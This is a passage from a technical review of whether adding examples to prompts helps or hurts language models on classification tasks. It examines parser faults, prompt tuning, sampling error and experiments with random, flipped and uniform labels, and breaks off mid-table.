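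Bertsch and colleagues reply that the models were already doing badly with short prompts on the tasks where long prompts failed. On one task, accuracy was near zero throughout, and on another it fell as the number of examples rose from one to ten. The models may therefore have failed because they couldn't do these tasks, rather than because they were given too many examples.

None of this shows that many examples beat a good zero-shot prompt. The largest gains are measured against a baseline of ten examples, and on a task with 151 labels, ten examples leave out at least 141 labels. A zero-shot prompt that listed and explained all the labels would be a stronger baseline.

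### Why the results differ

The number of classes explains part of the disagreement. A thousand examples spread over 151 classes is fewer than seven per class, while 160 examples on a two-class task is 80 per class. By that measure, the over-prompting experiments used far more examples than the many-shot ones. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotions, compares the two kinds of task directly, with up to 128 examples. Most of the gain on the two-class task came within the first 16 to 32 examples, while accuracy on the task with several classes was still rising at 128.

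However, this doesn't explain the steep declines in the over-prompting study, which occurred on the 12-class task, not the two-class one. Bertsch and colleagues also saw at most a small drop on TREC, which has only six classes, even with very long prompts of random examples.

The rules for scoring answers may explain some of those declines. In their main experiments, Bertsch and colleagues allowed the models to produce only valid labels. Tang and colleagues let theirs write freely, and Llama 3.2 3B often assigned several classes to one requirement, with much worse results beyond 80 examples. That model may still have been able to tell the classes apart but stopped following the answer format. When Bertsch and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B write freely, however, these much stronger models gave fewer invalid labels as the number of examples grew, even after their accuracy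 had levelled off.

Prompt length is a less likely cause of the losses on software requirements. The texts average about 19 words, so 160 of them come to roughly 3,000 words, well within the context limits of all seven models. But a model can use a long prompt poorly even when it fits within the limit. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that added length alone eventually pushed accuracy below the zero-shot level, but apparently on reasoning problems rather than classification.

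Stronger models generally handle many examples better, but a model's size doesn't reliably predict how well it will do. On PURE, Mistral 7B kept improving with more examples while GPT-4o declined. Dikaios and colleagues found a similar contrast between two models of nearly the same size, which they tested on the same three inference tasks with up to 15 examples. Gemma 2 9B did best with 10 or 15 examples on every task, and Llama 3.1 8B did best with one. On QNLI, Llama's score only fell as the number of examples grew. The same set of examples for the same task can therefore be too many for one model but not for another.

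## The view that the comparison itself is faulty

On this view, many reported gaps between zero-shot and few-shot prompts come from how researchers ran the comparison. For example, a scoring program can extract answers more accurately from the responses to one prompt than from the responses to the other. Such faults can make few-shot prompts look better or worse than they are.

### Answers the parser missed

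Dwivedi and Soni's first parser made Llama 3.3 70B look far worse with examples than it was. With five examples, the model's macro F1 on AG News was 25.6 under the first parser and 78.5 under the corrected one, so the first parser had lowered the score by about two thirds. They call this a deflation of up to 206%, but that figure is how much higher the corrected score is than the first one.

The first parser also failed on 19.5% of the zero-shot answers, but it failed much more often when the prompt had examples. The losses below are in macro F1 points, relative to the zero-shot score under the same parser.

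| Examples | Answers the first parser couldn't read | Loss, first parser | Loss, corrected parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 25.4 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 43.0 | 27.2 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 49.1 | 19.1 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 54.0 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 28.3 | 12.6 |

Dwivedi and Soni give an example of a missed answer, a long sentence about an article on diplomacy that ends "I would classify this as: \*\*World\*\*". The right label is there, but it comes after an explanation and has asterisks around it.

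This example doesn't fit their set-up. The code they print for the first parser looks for a label name anywhere in the answer, so it would have found "World". Their 20-token limit would also have cut the sentence off before the label. As printed, the two parsers differ only on spellings such as "Science & Technology", which can't explain the 148 answers out of 200 that the second parser recovered with five-example prompts. The parser they ran was probably stricter than the printed one and accepted only a bare label.

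With two examples in the prompt, the corrected parser found a label in every answer, but the score was still 27 points below zero-shot. The corrected parser can make mistakes too, because it takes the first label name in the answer. It would read "This article on world trade belongs under Business" as World. But errors like this could explain the whole drop only if the parser misread about 54 of the 124 answers that the first parser missed, which seems too many. Reading those 124 answers would show whether it did.

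On maths problems, a parsing fault lowered the scores of zero-shot prompts. Cheng and colleagues found that common scoring scripts for GSM8K took the last number in the output as the answer, while models given no examples often put the answer in a marked box and kept writing. In one case the correct boxed answer was 6, but the script extracted 12. When the script extracted the boxed answer instead, zero-shot prompts did best. Under the old script, examples could raise the score even when "xxx" replaced the question and the working, as long as the phrase "So the answer is" remained. Those examples contained no mathematics, so they can only have helped with the form of the answer.

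Scoring can also exaggerate how much the wording of a prompt matters. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 templates. When they scored Gemma 2 9B on a set of science questions by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates. The standard deviation was 28 points, but it fell to half a point when another model judged the written answers. A careful rule-based parser gave similarly steady scores on competition maths, so a judge model isn't always necessary. But these tests varied the template rather than the examples, so they don't show that the order effects described earlier come from scoring.

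### Answers in the wrong form without examples

If *v* is the share of answers in a valid form and *a* is the accuracy among those answers, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = v \times a$$

Suppose a model gives half its answers in a valid form and gets 80% of those right, so it scores 40%. Examples then raise the valid share to 100% but lower the accuracy among valid answers to 70%. The score rises by 30 points, although the model may have become worse at telling the classes apart. (It may also have answered in a valid form mainly on the easier items, so *a* isn't a perfect measure of ability either.)

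Something like this probably accounts for much of Mistral 7B's 47-point gain in Ovcharov's news task. Without examples, the model got only 14 of 204 texts right, about half the chance level, and random guessing would score that low well under 1% of the time. On court decisions, which also had seven classes, it scored 29.6% without examples, about twice the chance level, and examples added only five points. Most of the other models also gained little on court decisions, so the contrast is only suggestive. Ovcharov's results table has no failure rate for Mistral 7B.

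Other studies report large gains that seem to have a similar cause. In *UA-Legal-Bench* (2026), a set of Ukrainian legal tasks, examples raised a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model's score from 51.8% to 90.4% on a task the paper calls "format-learnable". *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) measures formatting separately, in models that take speech as input. Adding one example to the prompt raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 66.8% to 98.0% in one model and from 60.1% to 98.6% in another. Better formatting did not mean that the models had learned to do the speech tasks.

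*Models Know Models Best* (2026) compares two formats for multiple-choice questions, one based on option letters and the other on the text of the answers. Examples helped much more with the format that suited the task less. Even with ten examples, though, models often scored lower in that format than in the better one.

Examples that correct the output format do help a user whose program needs a label. But a stricter instruction, or a setting that allows only valid labels, may correct the format with a shorter prompt.

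### Prompts tuned for one side

Researchers can also favour zero-shot or few-shot prompting by tuning the prompt for one of them. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) built APE, a system that has a language model write candidate instructions from a few input-output pairs, tests each one and keeps the best. They used it with InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, on 24 small tasks. APE picked each instruction for its zero-shot accuracy, and the researchers then added examples after the instruction. The examples made results worse on three tasks: finding a rhyme, naming the larger of two animals and giving the second letter of a word.

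The rhyming task shows how an instruction can clash with examples. One of the selected instructions was to write a function that capitalises the first letter of a word. InstructGPT responded by repeating the word with a capital letter, and the scoring program accepted this because every word rhymes with itself. Zero-shot accuracy was 100%, but adding examples of real rhymes, such as "sing" and "ring", reduced it to 3%. Another selected instruction was to give a rhyming word. Its accuracy was 55% without examples and 61% with them.

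If *Z(p)* is the zero-shot accuracy of instruction *p* and *F(p)* is its accuracy with examples, the unfair comparison is

$$Z(p^*) \;\text{ against }\; F(p^*), \qquad \text{where } p^* = \arg\max_p Z(p)$$

The instruction is the best one for zero-shot prompts but may work poorly with few-shot prompts. A fair comparison would choose the best instruction for each separately or average the results for both over the same instructions. Zhou and colleagues found that choosing instructions by their few-shot accuracy reduced the drop on rhymes. But the conflict between instruction and examples is unusually obvious in that task, and sentiment analysis of film reviews was among the 21 tasks where they saw no such drop.

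Tuning can favour few-shot prompts as well. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, pointed out that researchers often chose few-shot prompts with the help of many extra labelled texts. Someone who has only five labelled texts can't do that. To see what such a user could achieve, they chose templates by cross-validation:

1. Hold out one of the five examples and put the other four in the prompt.
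2. Record how probable the model makes the correct answer for the held-out example.
3. Repeat for each example and keep the template with the best average.

In a test of nine GPT-2 and GPT-3 models on 41 kinds of factual question, with about 12 prompt templates for each kind, the templates chosen by cross-validation or a similar method scored five to seven points below the best template on average. For models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, a template chosen by cross-validation had only about a 56% chance of beating one chosen at random. Using more examples to choose the template, up to 40, didn't clearly help.

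On three classification tasks, including the inference tasks RTE and CB, the chosen templates again generally scored several points below the best. The few-shot scores published in that period may therefore be higher than a user with a few labelled texts would get.

Perez and colleagues argue that researchers should count every labelled text they use to design a prompt as part of its training data. That would include the 250 labelled texts Li and colleagues used to find a good order of examples, and the pairs APE used to select its "zero-shot" instructions.

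### Chance in the test items and in the examples

For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* test items, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 0.042$$

A score of 90% on 200 items is compatible with a true accuracy from about 86% to 94%, so a difference of two or three points between prompts is weak evidence that one is better.

When both prompts are tested on the same items, the uncertainty in the difference between their scores depends on the items that only one of them gets right. Cheng and colleagues compared zero-shot and eight-shot prompts for Llama 3.1 8B on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K. The model got 92 problems wrong only without examples and 91 wrong only with them. The scores therefore differed by one problem, although the examples changed the outcome on 183. The standard error of the difference is about √183/1319,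 or one percentage point, so the examples could have helped or hurt by up to two points.

The choice of examples adds a second source of chance. If accuracy has a standard deviation of σ_set between example sets and σ_item from the sampling of test items, the standard error of a mean over *m* sets is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{set}}^2}{m} + \sigma_{\text{item}}^2}$$

when every set faces the same items. Take a σ_set of 2.8 points, the average that Li and colleagues found on AG News, and a σ_item of 2.1, which is right for 90% accuracy on 200 items. With one example set, the 95% margin is 6.9 points. Testing on 1,000 items reduces it only to 5.8, while using ten example sets on the original 200 items reduces it to 4.5.

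Dwivedi and Soni's permutation tests cover only the first source. Such a test shuffles the answers between the zero-shot and few-shot conditions and checks how often the shuffled difference is as large as the real one. All the few-shot answers came from one set of examples, so the test can't measure how much another set would change the score.

Researchers still use fixed example sets. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the same examples throughout each evaluation, but its prompts have 100 to 300 of them, so the choice of examples probably matters less.

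One of Dwivedi and Soni's statistics also makes their results look more certain than they are. For Llama 3.1 8B's rise from 52.5 to 86.6, they report an effect size of 10.98. This is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, and a value above 1.2 already counts as very large. For items that are simply right or wrong, and treating macro F1 as accuracy, it should be

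$$d = \frac{0.866 - 0.525}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(0.525 \times 0.475 + 0.866 \times 0.134)}} \approx \frac{0.341}{0.427} \approx 0.8$$

They attribute the high effect size to near-zero variance without examples, but right-or-wrong scores vary most when accuracy is near 50%. They seem to have divided by the standard error of the whole test score, about 3 points here, instead of the standard deviation between articles. That would make the effect size grow with the number of test items. It would also explain why Gemini Flash Lite's gain of 3.6 points has a "very large" effect size of 1.70 but a *p*-value of 0.23. Calculated from individual items, the effect size is about 0.12.

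### Which losses remain

Without examples, a model may answer in the wrong format, which lowers its zero-shot score. Such errors can't make few-shot prompts look worse than zero-shot prompts, though they can hide cases where few-shot prompts do worse. A reported few-shot loss still has to be checked for problems with parsing, tuning and sampling.

The small GPT-3's one-shot losses on AG News and DBPedia hold up best against this objection. Zhao and colleagues compared label probabilities, so parse failures can't explain the losses. They also used the same template with and without examples, and both losses were too large to blame on the choice of examples. The 11-point loss on CB is less certain because the test set has only about 56 items, which gives a margin of error of 13 points. ChatGPT's 6.7-point loss on tweets is slightly larger than the margin of error for 500 test items, but it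 comes from only three runs.

Among the large losses in newer models, none passes every check:

- Llama 3.3 70B's loss on AG News survived the parser correction, and the instruction was the same with and without examples. But there was only one example set at each shot count. The sets came from a fixed pool and may overlap, so losses at five shot counts aren't five independent results.
- GPT-5.4's 39-point loss on contract clauses is far too large to be chance in the test items. However, Simpson and colleagues used one set of examples and changed the wording of the prompt when they removed it.
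- Qwen3 235B lost at least 26 points on court outcomes with two example sets and three versions of the instructions. This is the best evidence from a recent large model, but *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* gives no parse-failure rate with these results. A change in the parser could also explain why what seems to be the same prompt got two very different scores. Chance in the test items could not, because both tests used the same decisions.

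Nemotron Super 3's few-shot loss in the court study is open to a different objection, because the model's own votes helped determine the correct label for 68 of the 273 decisions. If it voted without seeing examples, those labels may favour its zero-shot answers over its few-shot ones.

These losses fail different checks, so no single fault in the comparison can explain all of them. The faulty-comparison view is better at explaining their size. For instance, it accounts for 42 of the 54 points that Llama 3.3 70B appears to lose with five examples, but the other 12 need one of the other explanations.

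### How to run a fair comparison

A fair test would change only the examples and measure both kinds of chance:

1. Write an instruction that names the task, lists the labels and specifies the form of the answer, and use it word for word in both conditions. Repeat the test with several wordings, because formatting alone can change accuracy a lot. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) cites earlier work that recommends reporting the variation.
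2. Put equal effort into tuning both prompts, on labelled texts that are not in the test set. Report how many labelled texts and how many candidate prompts went into the choice.
3. Draw at least ten example sets at random, each in a random order. Report the mean, the standard deviation and the share of sets that score below zero-shot.
4. Report the parse-failure rate for each condition and read a sample of the raw answers. If possible, score the answers a second way, for example by allowing only valid labels.
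5. Use the same test items in both conditions, and report how many answers the examples corrected and how many they spoiled.

The number of test items depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. If *q* is the share of items that only one of the two prompts gets right, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* requires roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,q}{d^2}$$

In Cheng and colleagues' test of Llama 3.1 8B, *q* was about 14%. At that rate, detecting a four-point difference takes about 690 items, close to Dwivedi and Soni's own estimate of 700. Testing ten example sets at one shot count would then take 7,000 few-shot answers from each model, plus 700 zero-shot answers. Dwivedi and Soni collected 1,200 answers per model across all six shot counts.

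A researcher who needs only the average effect can draw a new set of examples for every test item. This requires no more model answers than using one fixed set, and it makes the result depend less on any single draw.

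## Whether models learn from the labels in the examples

A fair comparison can show that examples lowered a model's accuracy, but not how, so researchers have also changed the labels in the examples while keeping the texts the same. If a model ignores which label goes with which text, examples can only identify the task and the answer format, so wrong labels should not reduce accuracy. If it copies labels, its answers should follow the proportions and order of the labels in the examples. If it learns from the pairs of text and label, good examples should improve accuracy, adding more should improve it further, and wrong labels should cause the model to learn a wrong rule.

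The table shows the kinds of labels in these experiments, using two of the invented reviews from the first section:

| Labels | "Funny, warm and over too soon." | "I checked my watch every ten minutes." |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Positive | Negative |
| Random | Positive or Negative, by chance | Positive or Negative, by chance |
| Flipped | Negative | Positive |
| Abstract | 1 (for every good review) | 0 (for every bad review) |
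| Uniform | Negative | Negative |
| Nonsense | vex | orb |

### Random labels

In 2022, Min and colleagues tested random labels on six models with 0.8 billion to 175 billion parameters, using 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets and 16 examples per prompt. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points compared with correct ones, and by 2.6 points on average in classification. When every label was wrong, GPT-J scored only about ten points lower in classification than with correct labels, and still did better than with no examples.

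When scored on label probabilities, GPT-2 and GPT-J did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, even with correct labels, so wrong labels could do little to lower their accuracy there. Min and colleagues also used a second scoring method, which measures how probable the text is given each label. With that method, a 13-billion-parameter model did significantly better with no examples than with correctly labeled ones.

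*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) disputes the conclusion. It covers 17 classification datasets, mainly with GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and fits a straight line to the results:

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{share of correct labels}$$

Each percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.31 points. Random labels on a two-class task are right half the time, so at that rate they would lower accuracy by about 15 points. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. Labels mattered least on the datasets where the model did badly anyway.

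Accuracy can also hide an effect, because a model can become less sure of an answer and still choose it. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) therefore measured the log probability that models gave the correct label. It tested LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon models with every number of examples that would fit in the prompt. For Llama 2 70B on SST-2, random labels lowered the average log probability by 0.51 with the longest prompts. Since $e^{-0.51} \approx 0.60$, the typical probability of the correct label was about 40% lower.

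When a model could do the task at all, random labels almost always made its predicted probabilities worse, and the effect was stronger with more examples and in larger models. Min and colleagues would have missed much of this because they used 16 examples, did not measure probabilities and tested only one model with more than 20 billion parameters.

Lin and Lee predicted from their mixture model that a few randomly labelled examples would help a language model recognise the task, but that with many, it would start to fit the wrong labels. When they extended the random-label test beyond 32 examples, using models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 2, errors began to rise as predicted, much sooner than with correct labels.

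They found a similar turn in GPT-4 with sums whose answers followed an altered form of addition. The table gives the percentage of answers that were wrong under each rule:

| Number of examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong by ordinary addition | 75.0 | 36.2 | 33.9 | 49.3 | 79.3 | 85.1 |
| Wrong by the altered rule | 100.0 | 98.3 | 95.9 | 60.5 | 24.4 | 16.8 |

The first two examples made GPT-4 more likely to add normally, even though the answers in them followed an altered rule. With eight examples, it mostly used the altered rule. A strong model can therefore go from recognising a task to learning a new one within a few examples, at least in simple arithmetic.

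### Recognising a task and learning one

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested task recognition and task learning separately. To measure task recognition, they used an ordinary template with random labels, so the pairing of texts with labels carried no information. To measure task learning, they used abstract labels and a template that didn't mention the task. Even digits can carry a bias ("0" leans towards negative), so they reassigned the labels to the classes for each test item.

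Both tests used 16 datasets and GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When the labels were random, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of examples, and the smallest GPT-3 already scored about ten points above guessing with eight examples. When the labels were abstract, small models did poorly regardless of the number of examples, while large models kept improving with more examples. With only 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct, ordinary ones.

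If small models can't learn much from the labels, that could explain why examples so often hurt the small GPT-3 but helped the large one. Extra examples would add little once the small model had recognised the task, but they could still bias its answers.

Newer small models seem to be better at learning from the labels. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traces how three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters classify sentences with arbitrary labels. Some attention heads store each example's class at the position of its label, which lets the model look up the label that goes with the test item's class. Other heads suppress the most recent label, which counteracts recency bias. The same parts appear in one family of models ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

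### Flipped labels

Flipped labels are a harder test because the examples contradict what the label names mean. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in prompts with 16 examples per class and averaged the results over six two-class tasks. The test items kept their true labels, so a model that followed the flipped rule perfectly would score 0%, and one that ignored it would score as usual.

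When the labels in the examples were flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the flipped labels most of the time. Small models' accuracy fell only slightly, and none of the GPT-3 models fell clearly below 50%. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, did not fall below the accuracy of random guessing.

Instruction tuning had the opposite effect when the labels were "foo" and "bar", where the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM did 9.6 points better than PaLM of the same size. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes a model better at learning from labels but even more inclined to rely on what label names usually mean. Instruction tuning doesn't always prevent flipping, though, since text-davinci-002 flipped its answers despite being instruction-tuned.

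Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim that small models ignore flipped labels. Their models learned the flipped rule well enough to beat guessing, but predicted with less confidence than they did with ordinary labels. This gap had stopped shrinking by the time the prompt was full. An instruction explaining the flip helped when there were few examples but made no difference when there were many.

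In another test, the rule changed partway through the prompt. After equal numbers of examples with ordinary and flipped labels, the models favoured the rule they had seen last. Recency therefore affects which rule a model follows, as well as which label name it prefers.

To test whether models can learn from examples alone, Kossen and colleagues took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models who had written each one. The models could not have seen these messages in training, and all but one did better than guessing. Examples can therefore teach a model a rule it didn't already have, although recognizing a writer's style is a different kind of task from judging a review's sentiment.

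Other studies agree that labels matter but differ on how well models learn from flipped ones. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with about 1.2 billion parameters learned tasks with flipped labels. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), however, finds that prompting alone performed very poorly on such tasks and that fine-tuning did much better. In *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction* (2026), flipping the labels lowered performance more than leaving out the examples did.

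### Whether small models can follow flipped sentiment labels

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) concludes that models of 1 to 12 billion parameters can't follow flipped labels. The study covers eight models and eight tasks, with one to eight examples in each prompt. Its main measure, the semantic override rate, is the share of answers that are both correct and the same as the flipped label. The rate was zero throughout, but it had to be, because the flipped label is always wrong and no answer can meet both conditions.

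The accuracies in the paper's appendix are more useful. These are for SST-2:

| Model | Zero-shot | 1 correct | 8 correct | 1 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 90.5 | 82.7 | 91.9 | 78.5 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90.4 | 92.1 | 92.5 | 86.6 | 47.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 84.2 | 88.1 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 60.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.1 | 87.2 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 81.6 |
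| Gemma 3 12B | 89.6 | 90.2 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 63.0 |

With eight flipped examples, the base Llama model gave the flipped label about 63% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.4% with four flipped examples, so it was still falling fast at eight, the most tested. The instruction-tuned version gave the flipped label a little less often, as Flan-PaLM did. The flip had little effect on Gemma 3 4B's answers.

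The prompt also told the models to classify the sentiment of the review. A model that kept giving the true sentiment was following that instruction, so its answers don't prove that it couldn't learn the flipped rule.

### When one example hurts whatever its label

Krishna Kumar's tables also compare no examples, correct examples and flipped examples on the same task. Each test item had its own randomly drawn examples, which avoids the problem of a single fixed set. Some of the largest losses are on MRPC, where the model must say whether two sentences are similar or different in meaning:

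| Model on MRPC | Zero-shot | 1 correct | 1 flipped | 8 correct | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 67.6 | 33.6 | 33.5 | 42.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.2 | 46.5 | 47.2 | 64.6 | 44.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 75.9 | 64.7 | 69.9 | 65.8 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.2 | 76.2 | 75.8 | 74.5 | 69.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.6 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 78.0 | 72.2 |

One correctly labelled example halved the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Llama, and flipping the example's label made no difference. About two thirds of the sentence pairs in MRPC are similar, so a model that always answered "different" would score about 33%. A model that repeated the example's label would score about 56% with correct labels and 44% with flipped ones. The example therefore seems to have pushed the model towards "different" whichever label it carried, which neither copying the label nor learning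 from it explains.

These accuracies exclude parse failures, so a zero-shot score can look too high. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, parse failures made up 7.1% of the zero-shot answers on MRPC. If we count them all as wrong, its zero-shot accuracy is still 64.3%, almost 18 points above its one-shot score. The paper gives no such figure for the other models.

With eight correctly labeled examples, this Llama model returned to near its zero-shot score, but with eight flipped labels it did not. The model may have learned from the labels, but a change in label bias could also explain the difference. Most MRPC examples are correctly labeled "similar", so flipping the labels makes "different" the majority label.

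The paper also reports how often the 8-billion-parameter Llama gave the same answer with eight correctly labeled examples as it did zero-shot. From these figures we can estimate how many answers the examples changed from wrong to right, and how many from right to wrong. On SST-2, they corrected about 6% of all answers and made about 4% wrong, which raised accuracy by two points. On MRPC, they corrected about 27% and made at least as many wrong.

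### Uniform and nonsense labels

*In-Context Fixation*, by Liu, reports accuracies of 12% or less when all eight examples had the same wrong label. In the main task, base models read a description of an animal and answered "dog" or "cat". Liu also tested nonsense labels, replacing the labels in the examples with "foo", or with a mix of "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb".

When every label was "foo", the four models tested gave "foo" a probability above 92%. When the labels were a mix of five nonsense words, those words together received 42% to 67%. The right answer, "dog", received less than 0.2% in both cases. Liu concludes that a model treats the labels in the examples as a complete list of possible answers.

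This helps explain why random labels can lower accuracy only slightly, while giving every example the same label lowers it sharply. Random labels usually still include the right answer for the test item, but if all eight examples are labelled "cat", the prompt doesn't show that "dog" is a possible answer.

Models also copied the form of the labels. They gave "very" a probability of 74% to 98% as the first word of the answer when the labels were "very positive" and "very negative", but close to zero when the labels were just "positive".

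Liu argues that random nonsense labels count against the Bayesian account, because they fit no task from training and so should not stop the model from answering "dog". But a model using Bayesian inference could also infer that the task is to answer with one of these odd words. No instruction in the prompts ruled this out, so "vex" is a reasonable answer. The experiment shows that labels strongly influence what a model writes, but not that correct labels make it worse at classifying.

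### Looking inside the model

To find where uniform labels take effect, Liu used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. The model was Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers:

1. Run the model on a description of a dog after eight examples labelled "cat". The probability of "dog" averages 4.8%.
2. Run it on the same description after balanced, correctly labelled examples, and record the output of the attention layers at the last token. The probability of "dog" is now 44.3%.
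3. Repeat the first run, but replace the attention outputs in three of the layers with the recorded ones. The probability of "dog" rises to 43.1%.

Changing three layers at one position undid nearly all the damage. The average set of three layers, out of all 560 possible sets, undid only 18% of it, so the effect is concentrated in a few layers. But when Liu switched off the attention heads that seemed most responsible, the model still failed, which suggests that other parts of the model can cause the same failure.

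In Llama 3.2 1B, Liu also read off the answer that each layer would give if it were the last. With uniform "cat" labels, the middle layers favoured "dog" almost 100% of the time, but the final answer was never "dog". Liu takes this to mean that the model works out the right answer and then overrides it.

Even with balanced examples, accuracy fell from nearly 100% in the middle layers to 49% at the end. This is weaker evidence than it seems that correct examples also override correct answers from earlier layers, because the test used only dog descriptions. A layer that gave "dog" for every animal would also score 100%.

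A chat format can reduce the effect. Liu tested two instruction-tuned models with plain text prompts and found that uniform wrong labels lowered accuracy by 52 to 87 points compared with balanced labels. When the models' chat formats were used, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct lost only 18 points, and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct did better with the uniform labels than with the balanced ones, which Liu can't fully explain. Because only two models were tested and their results went in opposite directions, we can't say how much a chat format protects against misleading labels.

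### Balanced examples against no examples

Liu mentions in passing that Pythia, Llama and Qwen3-8B scored 90% to 100% without examples. With eight balanced, correct examples on the dog-or-cat task, Pythia-1B scored 56%, Llama 3.2 1B scored 51% and Qwen3-8B scored 86%. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the examples made the two smaller models perform much worse.

The comparison isn't reliable enough to support that. The paper doesn't include the zero-shot prompt or separate scores for each task and model. Its accuracy also counts only the dog descriptions, so a model biased toward "dog" regardless of the description would score very high without examples. The balanced scores are inconsistent too. One table gives Pythia-1B 56%, but another reports a 64-point gap between balanced and uniform labels, which is possible only if the balanced score was at least 64%.

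In the four-label test described earlier, balanced examples lowered Llama 3.2 1B's score from 95% to 78% and Pythia-1B's from 80% to 78%, but raised Qwen3-8B's from 82% to 92%.

Even Llama's 17-point loss depends on the scoring method. Liu's scoring checked only which label name had the highest probability. Without examples, Llama assigned the correct label a probability of only 0.2%, so it would almost never have produced that label if it had written its answer freely. Balanced examples raised that probability to 56%, so they would have greatly improved accuracy on freely written answers, even though they lowered it under Liu's scoring.

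### How the five explanations fare

Label bias explains the results with uniform labels well, but not completely. Contextual calibration raised Pythia-1B's accuracy with uniform labels from 0% to 100% on an arithmetic task and from 0% to 60% on the animal task, but left it at 0% on a negation task. The one-shot losses on MRPC are also hard to explain by majority label or recency bias, because flipping the example's label should then have changed the result, and it did not. The presence of an example, whatever its label, could still have caused a bias.

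The wrong-task view can explain those MRPC losses if a single pair of sentences makes the task less clear to the model. GPT-4's results on the altered sums also support this view, since the first examples made the model more likely to do a familiar task instead of the one they demonstrated. But large models can learn a new rule from 16 or 32 examples, so this view can't easily explain a loss that persists with many correct examples.

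In the later experiments, random and flipped labels usually affected larger models more than smaller ones, so being able to do a task already doesn't protect a model from bad examples. Min and colleagues' results had seemed to support the opposite view, that labels matter less to capable models because they can already do the task. The SST-2 results still fit the milder claim that correct examples add little, because adding them left about 90% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's answers unchanged.

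This evidence adds the most support to the view that examples misrepresent the data. If models learn from the pairs of text and label, a few mislabelled or untypical examples can teach them the wrong rule, and a capable model may learn it faster. Lin and Lee's result also suggests a possible cause of over-prompting. If some of a dataset's labels are wrong, the first examples could help the model recognise the task while later ones teach it the errors. Tang and colleagues could test this by checking the labels on their software requirements and repeating the experiment without the examples with doubtful labels.

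Llama's loss on the animal task would probably become a gain under a different scoring rule, which also supports the view that the comparison is faulty. That view doesn't explain the 18-point loss on MRPC as easily, because the loss remains even when every unreadable zero-shot answer is counted as wrong.

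## Whether removing a suspected cause restores accuracy

Another way to test an explanation is to remove the suspected cause, keep the model, test items and everything else the same, and see whether accuracy recovers. This gives stronger evidence than a correlation, because two things can occur together without one causing the other. In the court-decision experiment, giving the examples realistic class proportions didn't restore accuracy, so unrealistic proportions were probably not the main problem.

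An intervention can also mislead if it removes more than the suspected cause, or if it raises zero-shot accuracy as much as few-shot accuracy. In the second case, the improvement has little to do with the examples.

### Random text in place of examples

Examples give a model new content, but they also make the prompt longer. In the 12-model study of Ukrainian news topics, Ovcharov tried to separate the two with the measurement of internal states mentioned earlier. An internal state is a long list of numbers that represents the text the model has read. Its distance from the zero-shot state is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two, and Ovcharov measured it both for the prompt with examples and for one with random text of the same length:

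$$\text{shift}_{\text{few}} = 1-\cos(h_{\text{zero}}, h_{\text{few}}), \qquad \text{shift}_{\text{random}} = 1-\cos(h_{\text{zero}}, h_{\text{random}})$$

Subtracting the second distance from the first gives the content delta, which is meant to capture the effect of what the examples contain.

Ovcharov tested the common assumption that examples do harm by distorting a model's internal state, so that a larger shift means a larger loss. The raw shift did not predict the gain from examples (*r* = 0.20), but the content delta did (rank correlation 0.65, *p* = 0.043). Ovcharov concludes that length had hidden the real pattern, which is that models benefit more when the content changes their internal states more.

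| Model | Shift with examples | Shift with random text | Content delta | Share due to length | Gain on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
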